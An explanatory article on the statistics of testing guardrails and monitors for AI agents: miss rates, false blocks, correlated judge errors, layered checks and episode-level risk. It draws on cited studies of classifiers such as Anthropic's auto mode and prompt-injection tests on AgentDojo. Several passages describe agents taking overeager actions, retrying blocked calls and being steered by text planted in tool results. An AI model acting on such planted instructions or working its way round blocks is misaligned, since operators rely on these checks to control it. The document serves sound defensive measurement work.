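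The gain also depends on how well the score predicts errors. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) compared several sampling methods on six datasets. On a breast-cancer dataset with 50 labels, selecting by score did slightly worse than random sampling. Dividing the data into groups and then selecting by score within each group did better, cutting the average squared error by about 40%. This combined method cut the error by almost 90% on MNIST handwritten digits, but on another set of digits, selecting by score alone worked better.

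### What 52 actions can show

Auto mode's 17% miss rate was measured on only 52 overeager actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Operators should therefore be prepared for it to miss nearly one in three such actions.

That range assumes nine misses, but Anthropic didn't publish the count, and nine may be wrong. The 6.6% it reports for the classifier's first stage isn't a whole number of misses out of 52, since three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%. Perhaps Anthropic averaged several runs, in which case the 17% could be an average too. An operator needs about 220 labelled violations to measure a miss rate near 17% to within five percentage points.

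Small test sets also make it hard to choose between checks. Ray had 23 judges score the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo and compared them by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted item. Their AUCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.86. But when Ray compared the other 22 judges with Gemma-2-9B, only Llama-3.1-8B was detectably worse, and a second statistical test didn't confirm that difference. The comparisons could typically detect only differences of about 0.10 or more, so a ranking of these judges would mostly reflect noise.

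### Zero failures

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If a check misses a share p of violations, the chance that it catches all n in a test is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3 ÷ n, known as the rule of three. A filter that catches all 300 violations in a test could still miss up to about 1% of violations. In *Counting the Uncounted*, the model had no false positives, but reviewers had confirmed only 27 reports without a pregnancy. By the rule of three, its false-positive rate could be as high as 11%, and the paper cautions that the perfect score is only a loose bound.

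The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, the testing company Trajectory Labs built 72 scenarios in which text from a tool or a web page was meant to make the agent do harm, and ran each scenario ten times. According to Anthropic, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. For 720 independent trials, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.4% on the failure rate. But ten runs of one scenario are likely to end the same way. If they always did, the test would contain only 72 independent trials, and the limit would be 4.2%.

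Most real cases fall between the two. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses a standard correction from survey statistics, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same group. With ten runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The 720 trials then carry as much information as 131 independent ones, and the limit is 2.3%. The true correlation is unknown and can't be estimated from this result, because every trial ended the same way.

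A bigger problem with using this result as a miss rate is that the models resisted nearly all the attacks themselves, which left auto mode almost nothing to catch. Without auto mode, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time, or about two times in 2,160 attempts if each of the three models faced 720. The zero is therefore a good result for the whole system but very little evidence of how reliable the check is.

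Confusing trials with groups of trials can also distort a failure rate above zero. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts led an older model, Claude 2, to give a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* notes that users receive responses, not prompts, and that nobody can calculate the rate per response from the published figures. For one of the four prompts, about half the responses were bad.

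The shop can group its labels by conversation. If the agent repeats a false claim about a jacket in six replies to one customer, those six labels are closer to one observation than to six. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for the standard error that accounts for such groups, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, estimates uncertainty by resampling whole groups instead of single items. Staff could also avoid the problem by labelling one random reply per conversation.

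### When most blocks are wrong

When violations are rare, most of a check's blocks can be mistaken even if its false-block rate is very low. The table applies Anthropic's two published rates for auto mode, a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-block rate, to 100,000 actions at three levels of prevalence (the share of actions that are violations).

| Prevalence | Violations blocked | Permitted actions blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
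|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 400 | 2% |

When 1 in 1,000 cases is a violation, only about one block in six is correct. The check is the same in every row. On a test set where half the cases were violations, more than 99% of its blocks would be correct, so precision measured on a balanced benchmark does not predict precision in use.

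How much a wrong block matters depends on what happens next. In auto mode, the agent usually has to make one more attempt. If an employee reviewed every block, they would find nothing wrong five times out of six and might soon stop looking carefully.

A count of blocks is also weak evidence that a check is useful. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a block by auto mode, and calls this evidence that it is "doing real work". But a 0.4% false-block rate alone would produce the same figure if each session had about 26 reviewed actions, all harmless. Somebody would have to label the blocked actions to find out how many were blocked correctly.

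### Labellers who disagree

In the worked example, the estimated miss rate depended on two replies that staff had labelled as violations. If a second person persuaded them that one of these was permitted, the estimate would fall from 40% to 25%. If she instead found a third violation, it would rise to 50%.

Simple agreement between two people doesn't reveal this kind of problem. Suppose two staff members each mark five of the 500 replies as violations, with only two in common. They agree on 494 of the 500 replies (98.8%), but on only two of the eight that either of them marked. Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, is about 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement. The shop should settle the six disputed replies, and probably clarify its policy, before calculating anything.

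Human labels are more accurate when more reviewers judge each item. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues compared ordinary reviewers' labels with those of policy experts. A majority vote of three reviewers had an F1 score 3.4 points higher than a single reviewer's in one policy area and 2.7 points higher in another. Human labels are therefore an imperfect standard too, and a study that uses one reviewer per item will count some of that reviewer's mistakes as errors by the check.

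### Correcting for a labelling model

Labelling thousands of replies by hand is expensive, so many operators have a model do it. Pinterest now labels its daily samples this way, at about 5% of the former cost per label. The model also makes errors, so the share of items it flags isn't the actual share of violations.

If the operator knows the model's error rates, it can correct for them. Sensitivity is the share of violations that the model flags, and specificity is the share of permitted items that it leaves alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

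true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the labelling model flags 3% of replies, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. The true violation rate is then (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.98 − 1), or about 1.3%. Of 10,000 replies, about 128 would be violations, and the model would flag 103 of them. It would also flag 2% of the other 9,872, or 197, so about two-thirds of the 300 flagged replies would be flagged wrongly.

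The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. Suppose the shop estimated the specificity from 200 permitted replies, of which the model wrongly flagged four. The true share of permitted replies that the model wrongly flags could then be from about 0.8% to 5%. If it were 0.8%, the corrected violation rate would be 2.8%. If it were above 3%, the corrected rate would be negative, so the data are consistent with no violations.

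Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for both this uncertainty and the uncertainty from the sample. In one of their examples, about 200 hand-labelled items narrow the interval to less than ten percentage points. That may be enough to compare two models' exam results, but not to measure a violation rate of around 1%. Measuring rare violations mainly requires many permitted items with reliable labels, because these are used to estimate the specificity. In an example from Dobi and colleagues, 0.1% of content breaks the rules and a model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, so about half of the measured violations are false.

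Among the shop's passed replies, a labelling model with 98% specificity would likewise wrongly mark about 1,970 of the 98,604 permitted ones as misses, five times the number of real misses. The shop would do better to use the model's output as a risk score, have staff label more of the replies it flags, and reweight the results.

Error rates measured on one agent may not apply to another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested this with two models that answered exam questions and two others that judged the answers. He summarised each judge's accuracy as J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), the denominator of the formula above. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than guessing. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Dividing by such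 a small number greatly magnifies any mistake. In one comparison, correcting both models' scores with shared error rates made the better model look clearly worse.

The shop could make the same mistake when it replaces the model behind its agent. If the new model phrases its replies differently, the labelling model may catch more or fewer violations than before, and using the old error rates would make it look as if the agent's behaviour had changed. Fiedler advises measuring J separately for each model first, and reusing one set of error rates only if the values are close.

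### Choosing a threshold from known violations

An operator that has chosen an acceptable miss rate can use conformal calibration to find a threshold that achieves it, without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. The operator scores n known violations and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. It then multiplies n + 1 by the target miss rate, rounds down to a whole number k, and sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score.

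The method works because a new violation from the same source is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions when ranked by score among n old ones. Its chance of scoring below the k-th lowest old score is therefore at most k ÷ (n + 1). With 39 old violations and a target of 5%, k is 40 × 0.05 = 2, so the threshold is the second-lowest score and a new violation has at most a 5% chance of getting through.

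Ray applied this to the 23 judges. He repeatedly split the test's 35 violations into two halves, set the threshold on one half, and tested it on the other. At a target of 5%, every judge had to block everything.

The reason is that there were too few violations. Calibration used half of the 35 violations, which is 17 or 18. With 18, k is 19 × 0.05 = 0.95, which rounds down to zero, so no score can serve as the threshold. Even the lowest violation score would be too risky, because a new violation could score below it 1 time in 19, or 5.3%. Only blocking everything guarantees 5%. A perfect judge would have had the same result, so it isn't evidence that the 23 judges were bad. A 5% target requires at least 19 calibration violations, and a 1% target requires at least 99.

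Looser targets did produce usable thresholds, but these could block most permitted requests. At a 10% target, k is 1, so the threshold is the lowest score of any calibration violation. Gemma-2-9B then missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of permitted requests. At 20%, it missed 13.8% of violations, though there were so few violations that the true rate could have been as high as 26.4%. Ray tried four targets on each judge, for a total of 92 combinations. The judge blocked everything in 24 of them, and the miss rate was within the target in only 26 once he allowed for uncertainty.

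Even with plenty of data, the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration samples, so one unlucky sample can give a threshold that misses more violations than the guaranteed rate. The guarantee also requires future violations to resemble the ones used for calibration. If the shop invents 100 obvious violations to reach the required number, the guarantee will cover only obvious violations. The false-block rate is easier to calibrate because every operator has thousands of examples of legitimate traffic.

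### Test data that shaped the check

A check usually does better on examples that its developers used while building it. Anthropic used its set of overeager actions to tune the first stage of auto mode's classifier and to decide what input the classifier should receive. If that set is the 52 actions used to measure the published 17% miss rate, as the description suggests, the true rate may be somewhat higher.

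A test set that the developers never see can show whether a classifier has improved on more than the examples they learned from. Apollo Research gave Anthropic one set of synthetic attacks to learn from and withheld another. When Apollo tested the improved classifier on the withheld set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those it had caught, so the improvement extended beyond the attacks Anthropic had seen.

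Public benchmarks carry a related risk, because the judge model may have been trained on their examples. The shop can avoid both problems by measuring on replies written after the last change to the filter. Once staff have used those replies to fix the filter, they need new ones for the next measurement.

### Drift

A measured failure rate describes one version of the check, on one policy, in one period. The rate can change when returns rise after Christmas, the shop changes its return policy from 30 days to 60, or a vendor updates the model behind the filter. Anthropic noted in its comparison with OpenAI's Codex that OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer a week earlier, which could change the results.

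Changing the labeller can change the measured violation rate even when the traffic stays the same. In one of Pinterest's policy areas, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 4 percentage points more violations than a single human reviewer, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 14 points fewer. Switching from Gemini to Claude would therefore remove a sixth or more of the measured violations. To limit this problem, Dobi and colleagues fix the model version where they can, retest the labeller on expert-labelled examples after every update, and relabel old samples when a policy changes. Outdated risk scores mattered less. When the researchers made the scores much less accurate in a simulation, the reweighted estimates stayed correct, although the confidence intervals became 63% wider.

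Drift takes longer to detect with small samples. If the share of bad replies among those the shop's filter passes doubled from 0.4% to 0.8%, a monthly sample of 500 would contain four violations on average instead of two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change between two months, staff would need to label about 5,800 randomly chosen replies from each month. Pinterest uses 10,000 to 100,000 model-written labels a day to detect weekly changes of about 5% to 6.5%.

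The shop can get an earlier warning from figures that need no labels, such as the share of replies the filter blocks and the distribution of its scores. If either shifts suddenly, the shop can label a new sample right away instead of waiting for the end of the month. The shift alone doesn't show whether the agent, the customers or the filter has changed.

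## Failure rates over several checks and many steps

A miss rate describes one decision by one check. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a task, and several checks may examine each call, so an operator also needs to know how often a task includes a violation that every check missed.

### How risk grows over an episode

Suppose an agent has a chance q of requesting a violation at each step, and the check misses a share β of violations. The chance that a violation gets through at one step is q × β, so the chance that none does is 1 − qβ. If the steps are independent, the chance that none gets through in H steps is (1 − qβ)^H. The risk for the whole episode is therefore:

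episode risk = 1 − (1 − qβ)^H

The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode missed 17% of overeager actions. The published results don't include how often Claude Code attempts such actions, so this example assumes one step in 1,000 (q = 0.1%). Over 1,000 steps, the risk of at least one overeager action getting past the classifier is 1 − (1 − 0.00017)^1,000, or about 16%. Without the check, the risk of at least one such action would be 63%. The table shows the risk for other values of q and H, with the same miss rate.

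| Steps | q = 0.01% | q = 0.1% | q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.7% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1.7% | 16% | 82% |

An operator has to estimate q from its own traffic, and a tenfold error in q can matter more than the uncertainty in β. If auto mode's true miss rate is between 9% and 30%, the 16% figure becomes a range of 9% to 26%.

A single short episode carries little risk. A refund conversation at the shop might take five steps, which at the same rates gives a 0.085% chance that a violation gets through. Over 1,000 such conversations, the chance of at least one is 57%.

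According to Ray, the formula holds only if violations are equally likely at every step and independent of each other, the check's errors are also independent, and a block does not affect what the agent requests next. Real tasks are unlikely to meet these conditions. Suppose one task in ten is ambiguous and has a 1% chance of a violation at each step, while the other nine have none. The average q is still 0.1%, but the risk for a randomly chosen task of 1,000 steps is only 8%, half of what the formula gives. The risk is lower because the same expected number of violations is concentrated in fewer tasks.

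Whatever the dependence between steps, the risk can't exceed H × q × β, which is 17% in this example, as long as q and β are the true averages with the check running. Ray uses a bound of this kind to calibrate a check for whole episodes. To keep the risk below 5% over 20 steps, even if every step might be a violation, the miss rate per step must be at most 0.25%. Calibrating a threshold to that target takes at least 399 known violations, compared with 19 for a single step. The operator can avoid this increase by recording the lowest score among the violations in each past episode and setting the threshold from those scores. Then 19 episodes are enough, if future episodes resemble them.

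### What a second check adds

Suppose the harness blocks a call if either of two checks flags it, and each check misses 10% of violations. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. If they always miss the same violations, both miss 10% and the second check adds nothing. If they never miss the same one, no violation gets through. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula, where β₁ and β₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses:

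both miss = β₁β₂ + ρ × √(β₁(1 − β₁) × β₂(1 − β₂))

For two checks that each miss 10%, this is 1% + 9% × ρ.

The extra check can also block more permitted calls. If each of two checks wrongly blocks 2% of permitted calls, together they block 2% when they flag the same calls and 4% when they flag different ones. Checks that wrongly block the same permitted calls may still miss different violations, so an operator has to measure the overlap separately for each kind of error.

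The harness could instead block a call only when both checks flag it, as auto mode does with its two stages. This makes false blocks rarer, but a violation gets through if either check misses it. If each check independently misses 10% of violations, the combination misses 19%.

Combining separate measurements of each safeguard can still give the wrong failure rate for the whole system. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards around a language model, several of them set to block only 1% of ordinary instructions. They predicted from tests of each safeguard alone that the full stack would refuse 60% of a set of harmless prompts, but it refused 83%. These rates are far too high to apply to a shop, partly because some test prompts were chosen to provoke false refusals. The gap between the predicted and actual rates is more informative. It may have arisen because some safeguards alter the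 prompt, so the next one receives different text than it did when tested alone.

The order of the checks also matters, because a strict check can only stop calls that reach it. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested a guardrail called AttriGuard on matched pairs of actions, such as a transfer to the person the user named and one to somebody else. AttriGuard first tests whether the agent would still request the call if text from outside sources had less influence. Calls that pass run automatically, and a later check reviews only the rest.

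That later check blocked about 85% of the unauthorised actions it received and 67% of the authorised ones (calculated from the published rates). But 57.5% of the unauthorised actions never reached it, compared with 29.2% of the authorised ones. Overall, AttriGuard blocked 36.3% of unauthorised actions and 47.1% of authorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Testing only the later check would have made the system look much better.

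### How often models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes, though operators often hope they won't. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one collection with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

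When a check can only allow or block, two models that both misjudge an item always give the same verdict, so it is more useful to measure how often both are wrong on the same item. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A third of the items were those that human annotators disagreed on most, so some of the answers counted as shared errors may be defensible readings. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

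The design effect that reduces the value of repeated trials also applies to judges. With k judges and an average error correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is:

effective judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Kohli's nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones, and adding more of the same kind could never bring the total above about 2.6.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models by asking them to pick the better of two replies. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. On a harder set of replies about safety, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly below their average individual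 accuracy of 71%.

Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had a lower correlation, 0.21. The correlation between leading models' errors and small models' errors was only 0.07. The table applies these figures to two checks that each miss 10% of violations. The last column uses the episode formula with q = 0.1% and 1,000 steps.

| Where the correlation comes from | Correlation | Both checks miss | Episode risk |
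|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| A leading model and a small one (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Small open-weight judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| Three leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 6.0% | 5.9% |
| Identical misses | 1 | 10% | 9.5% |

On these figures, adding a second leading model would lower the episode risk from 9.5% to 5.9%, a useful reduction but far smaller than independent errors would give. The correlations come from comparing replies and sentences, not from reviewing tool calls, so they are only a rough guide. The 0.07 correlation is also of limited use because the small models chose the better reply only about two-thirds of the time. A check built on one would probably miss far more than 10% of violations and add many false blocks.

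The shop can run both checks on the same labelled violations and count how many get past both, so it doesn't need to estimate a correlation.

### Combining a rule with a judge

A fixed rule and a judge may have fewer misses in common because they decide so differently. A rule that compares refunds with a limit catches every refund above it, however persuasive the conversation, but always allows the $180 refund on the wrong order. A judge that receives the conversation and the order record might catch the wrong order, but might also accept a customer's false claim that a manager had approved a larger refund. The two can still fail together if they depend on the same facts. For example, if the database lists a final-sale jacket as an ordinary one, both will allow the refund.

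In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 fixed rules for the parts of τ²-bench's retail, airline and telecom policies that a check on tool calls can enforce. They ran agents based on five Qwen models on the benchmark's tasks with and without the rules. Without the rules, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data. With the rules they made none, which the design guarantees because the same rules define which calls are forbidden.

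A language model then judged the completed episodes against the full written policies. It found violations in 9.7% of episodes without the rules and 5.6% with them, so over half of the problems it could detect remained. Some of these are probably violations that the rules didn't cover, and others are the judge's mistakes, because it could overlook evidence that the rules had used. The judge was also one of the five models under test, so it graded some of its own work.

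### What happens after a block

The episode formula doesn't account for what happens after a block, when the agent usually continues. It may find a permitted way to finish the task, try another forbidden one or give up. *MENTOR* (2026) describes agents that, without guidance, repeat the blocked call or try other blocked calls until they run out of steps. Explaining the block doesn't always help. Agents checked by DynaGuard often repeated a blocked call and got the same explanation again, because the judge's input included the calls that had run but not the ones it had blocked. MENTOR instead suggests a specific call that the policy allows, such as a corrected version or a missing earlier step. The guardrail in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) returns feedback and allows a set number of retries, then blocks the call permanently and alerts a person.

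Sankar and colleagues measured how much explaining refusals helps agents. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the rules. With the rules, they completed 68.9% when told only that a blocked call hadn't run, and 70.9% when also told which rule they had broken and given a hint. With explanations, agents later completed 48 refused actions in a permitted form, up from 34 without them, but both numbers are small compared with the 1,702 calls blocked across the two conditions. The largest model did worse with explanations, completing 71.2% of tasks instead of 75.9%. Each task ran only once per condition, so small differences may be due to chance.

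Retries also give a violation more chances to get through. If a check misses 17% of violations and an agent tries three different versions of the same forbidden action, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%, assuming the misses are independent. The chance would be lower for a check that gives similar calls similar scores. Auto mode's limit of three blocks in a row keeps the agent from retrying indefinitely.

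Ray proves that tests of a judge on recorded episodes can't, in general, predict how well the whole agent will perform. Suppose two shops use the same judge, and their agents behave identically when nothing blocks them. After a blocked refund, one agent passes the customer to staff, while the other requests a different forbidden refund. The shops' records from before they installed the judge would be the same, and so would the judge's error rates on them. The difference would show up only when the agents ran with the judge active.

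A check can also use its own earlier blocks as evidence. Ray worked through a two-step example in which a second request is much more likely to be a violation after a suspicious blocked request than after an innocent one. With the episode risk limited to 5%, the best check with a full memory blocked an average of 0.55 permitted requests per episode. A check that used only the current score and step number blocked 0.86, and one with a fixed threshold blocked 1.14. The example is invented, but it suggests that a judge should receive the record of blocked calls as well as completed ones.

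### Reruns with the checks on

In July 2026, Ray published a test of this kind on AgentDojo's banking, travel, office and messaging tasks. The test planted text in the tools' results to make the agent do something the user hadn't requested, so each episode had a clear security outcome. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B and completed 949 episodes with no judge, 949 with a 7-billion-parameter judge, and 949 with a 3-billion-parameter judge that had a stricter threshold.

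| Condition | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7B judge, looser threshold | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3B judge, stricter threshold | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The stricter judge prevented most of the attacks by blocking over three-quarters of everything the agent tried to do. In the 560 office episodes, where no attack succeeded even without a judge, it blocked 85% of calls and lowered task completion from 26.4% to 16.3% with no security benefit. The lighter blocking had little effect on task completion, but its reduction in attacks was not statistically significant across the task groups. These results compare two particular settings, so they don't show that a smaller judge is safer than a larger one.

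A good score on a fixed test set didn't guarantee a useful check either. Gemma-2-9B had an AUC of 0.81 on Ray's set of instructions, close to the best of the 23 judges. When it reviewed calls during the banking tasks, its strictest setting blocked 35% of them. Successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144, which could be due to chance, while task completion fell from 41% to 33%.

Ray also reran 389 matched episodes and compared each outcome with and without a judge. With the stricter judge, 34 attacks succeeded only when the judge was absent and 5 only when it was present. With the lighter judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a judge to blocks that sent the agent down a different path, where another attack worked.

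Some of these reversals may have happened only because the agent behaved differently from run to run. In the larger test, the lighter judge blocked nothing in the travel tasks, yet nine attacks succeeded with it and eight without. The 5 and 22 are therefore upper limits on the number of attacks that the judges caused in these runs. Running the condition without a judge twice would show how many outcomes change by chance. This variation is much too small to explain the stricter judge's overall benefit.

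An operator should test the whole agent on the same tasks with and without its checks, repeating each condition several times. The shop could do this in a copy of its system with simulated customers and no real money. It should count the wrong refunds that went through, the valid requests the agent completed and the calls the checks blocked. It should also examine what the agent did after each block, including what it told the customer.

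### What a guardrail test should report

Ray proposes a minimum standard for reporting such tests. The table restates its four items and gives made-up entries for the shop's refund check.

| What to report | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| What kinds of policy the check can express, and which facts it receives and trusts | Limits on amounts, dates and customers; facts from the order database and the customer's login |
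| The target miss rate and false-block rate, not only a summary score such as AUC | Misses at most 10% of bad refunds and blocks at most 2% of valid ones |
| Whether the agent learns that a call was blocked, with paired reruns to show how its behaviour changes | The agent receives the reason; 300 test conversations run with and without the check |
| For any guaranteed error rate, the examples behind it, why future cases should resemble them, and how much deliberate manipulation it allows for | Labelled refunds from the past three months; no guarantee after a policy change or against attackers |

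When blocks affect later steps, Ray also recommends reporting task success and the total loss from blocking over an episode. Anthropic's March 2026 results for auto mode include both error rates, the source of the test actions and what the agent receives after a block. They don't include a comparison of the same tasks with and without the classifier, which Ji and colleagues made on their ambiguous server tasks.
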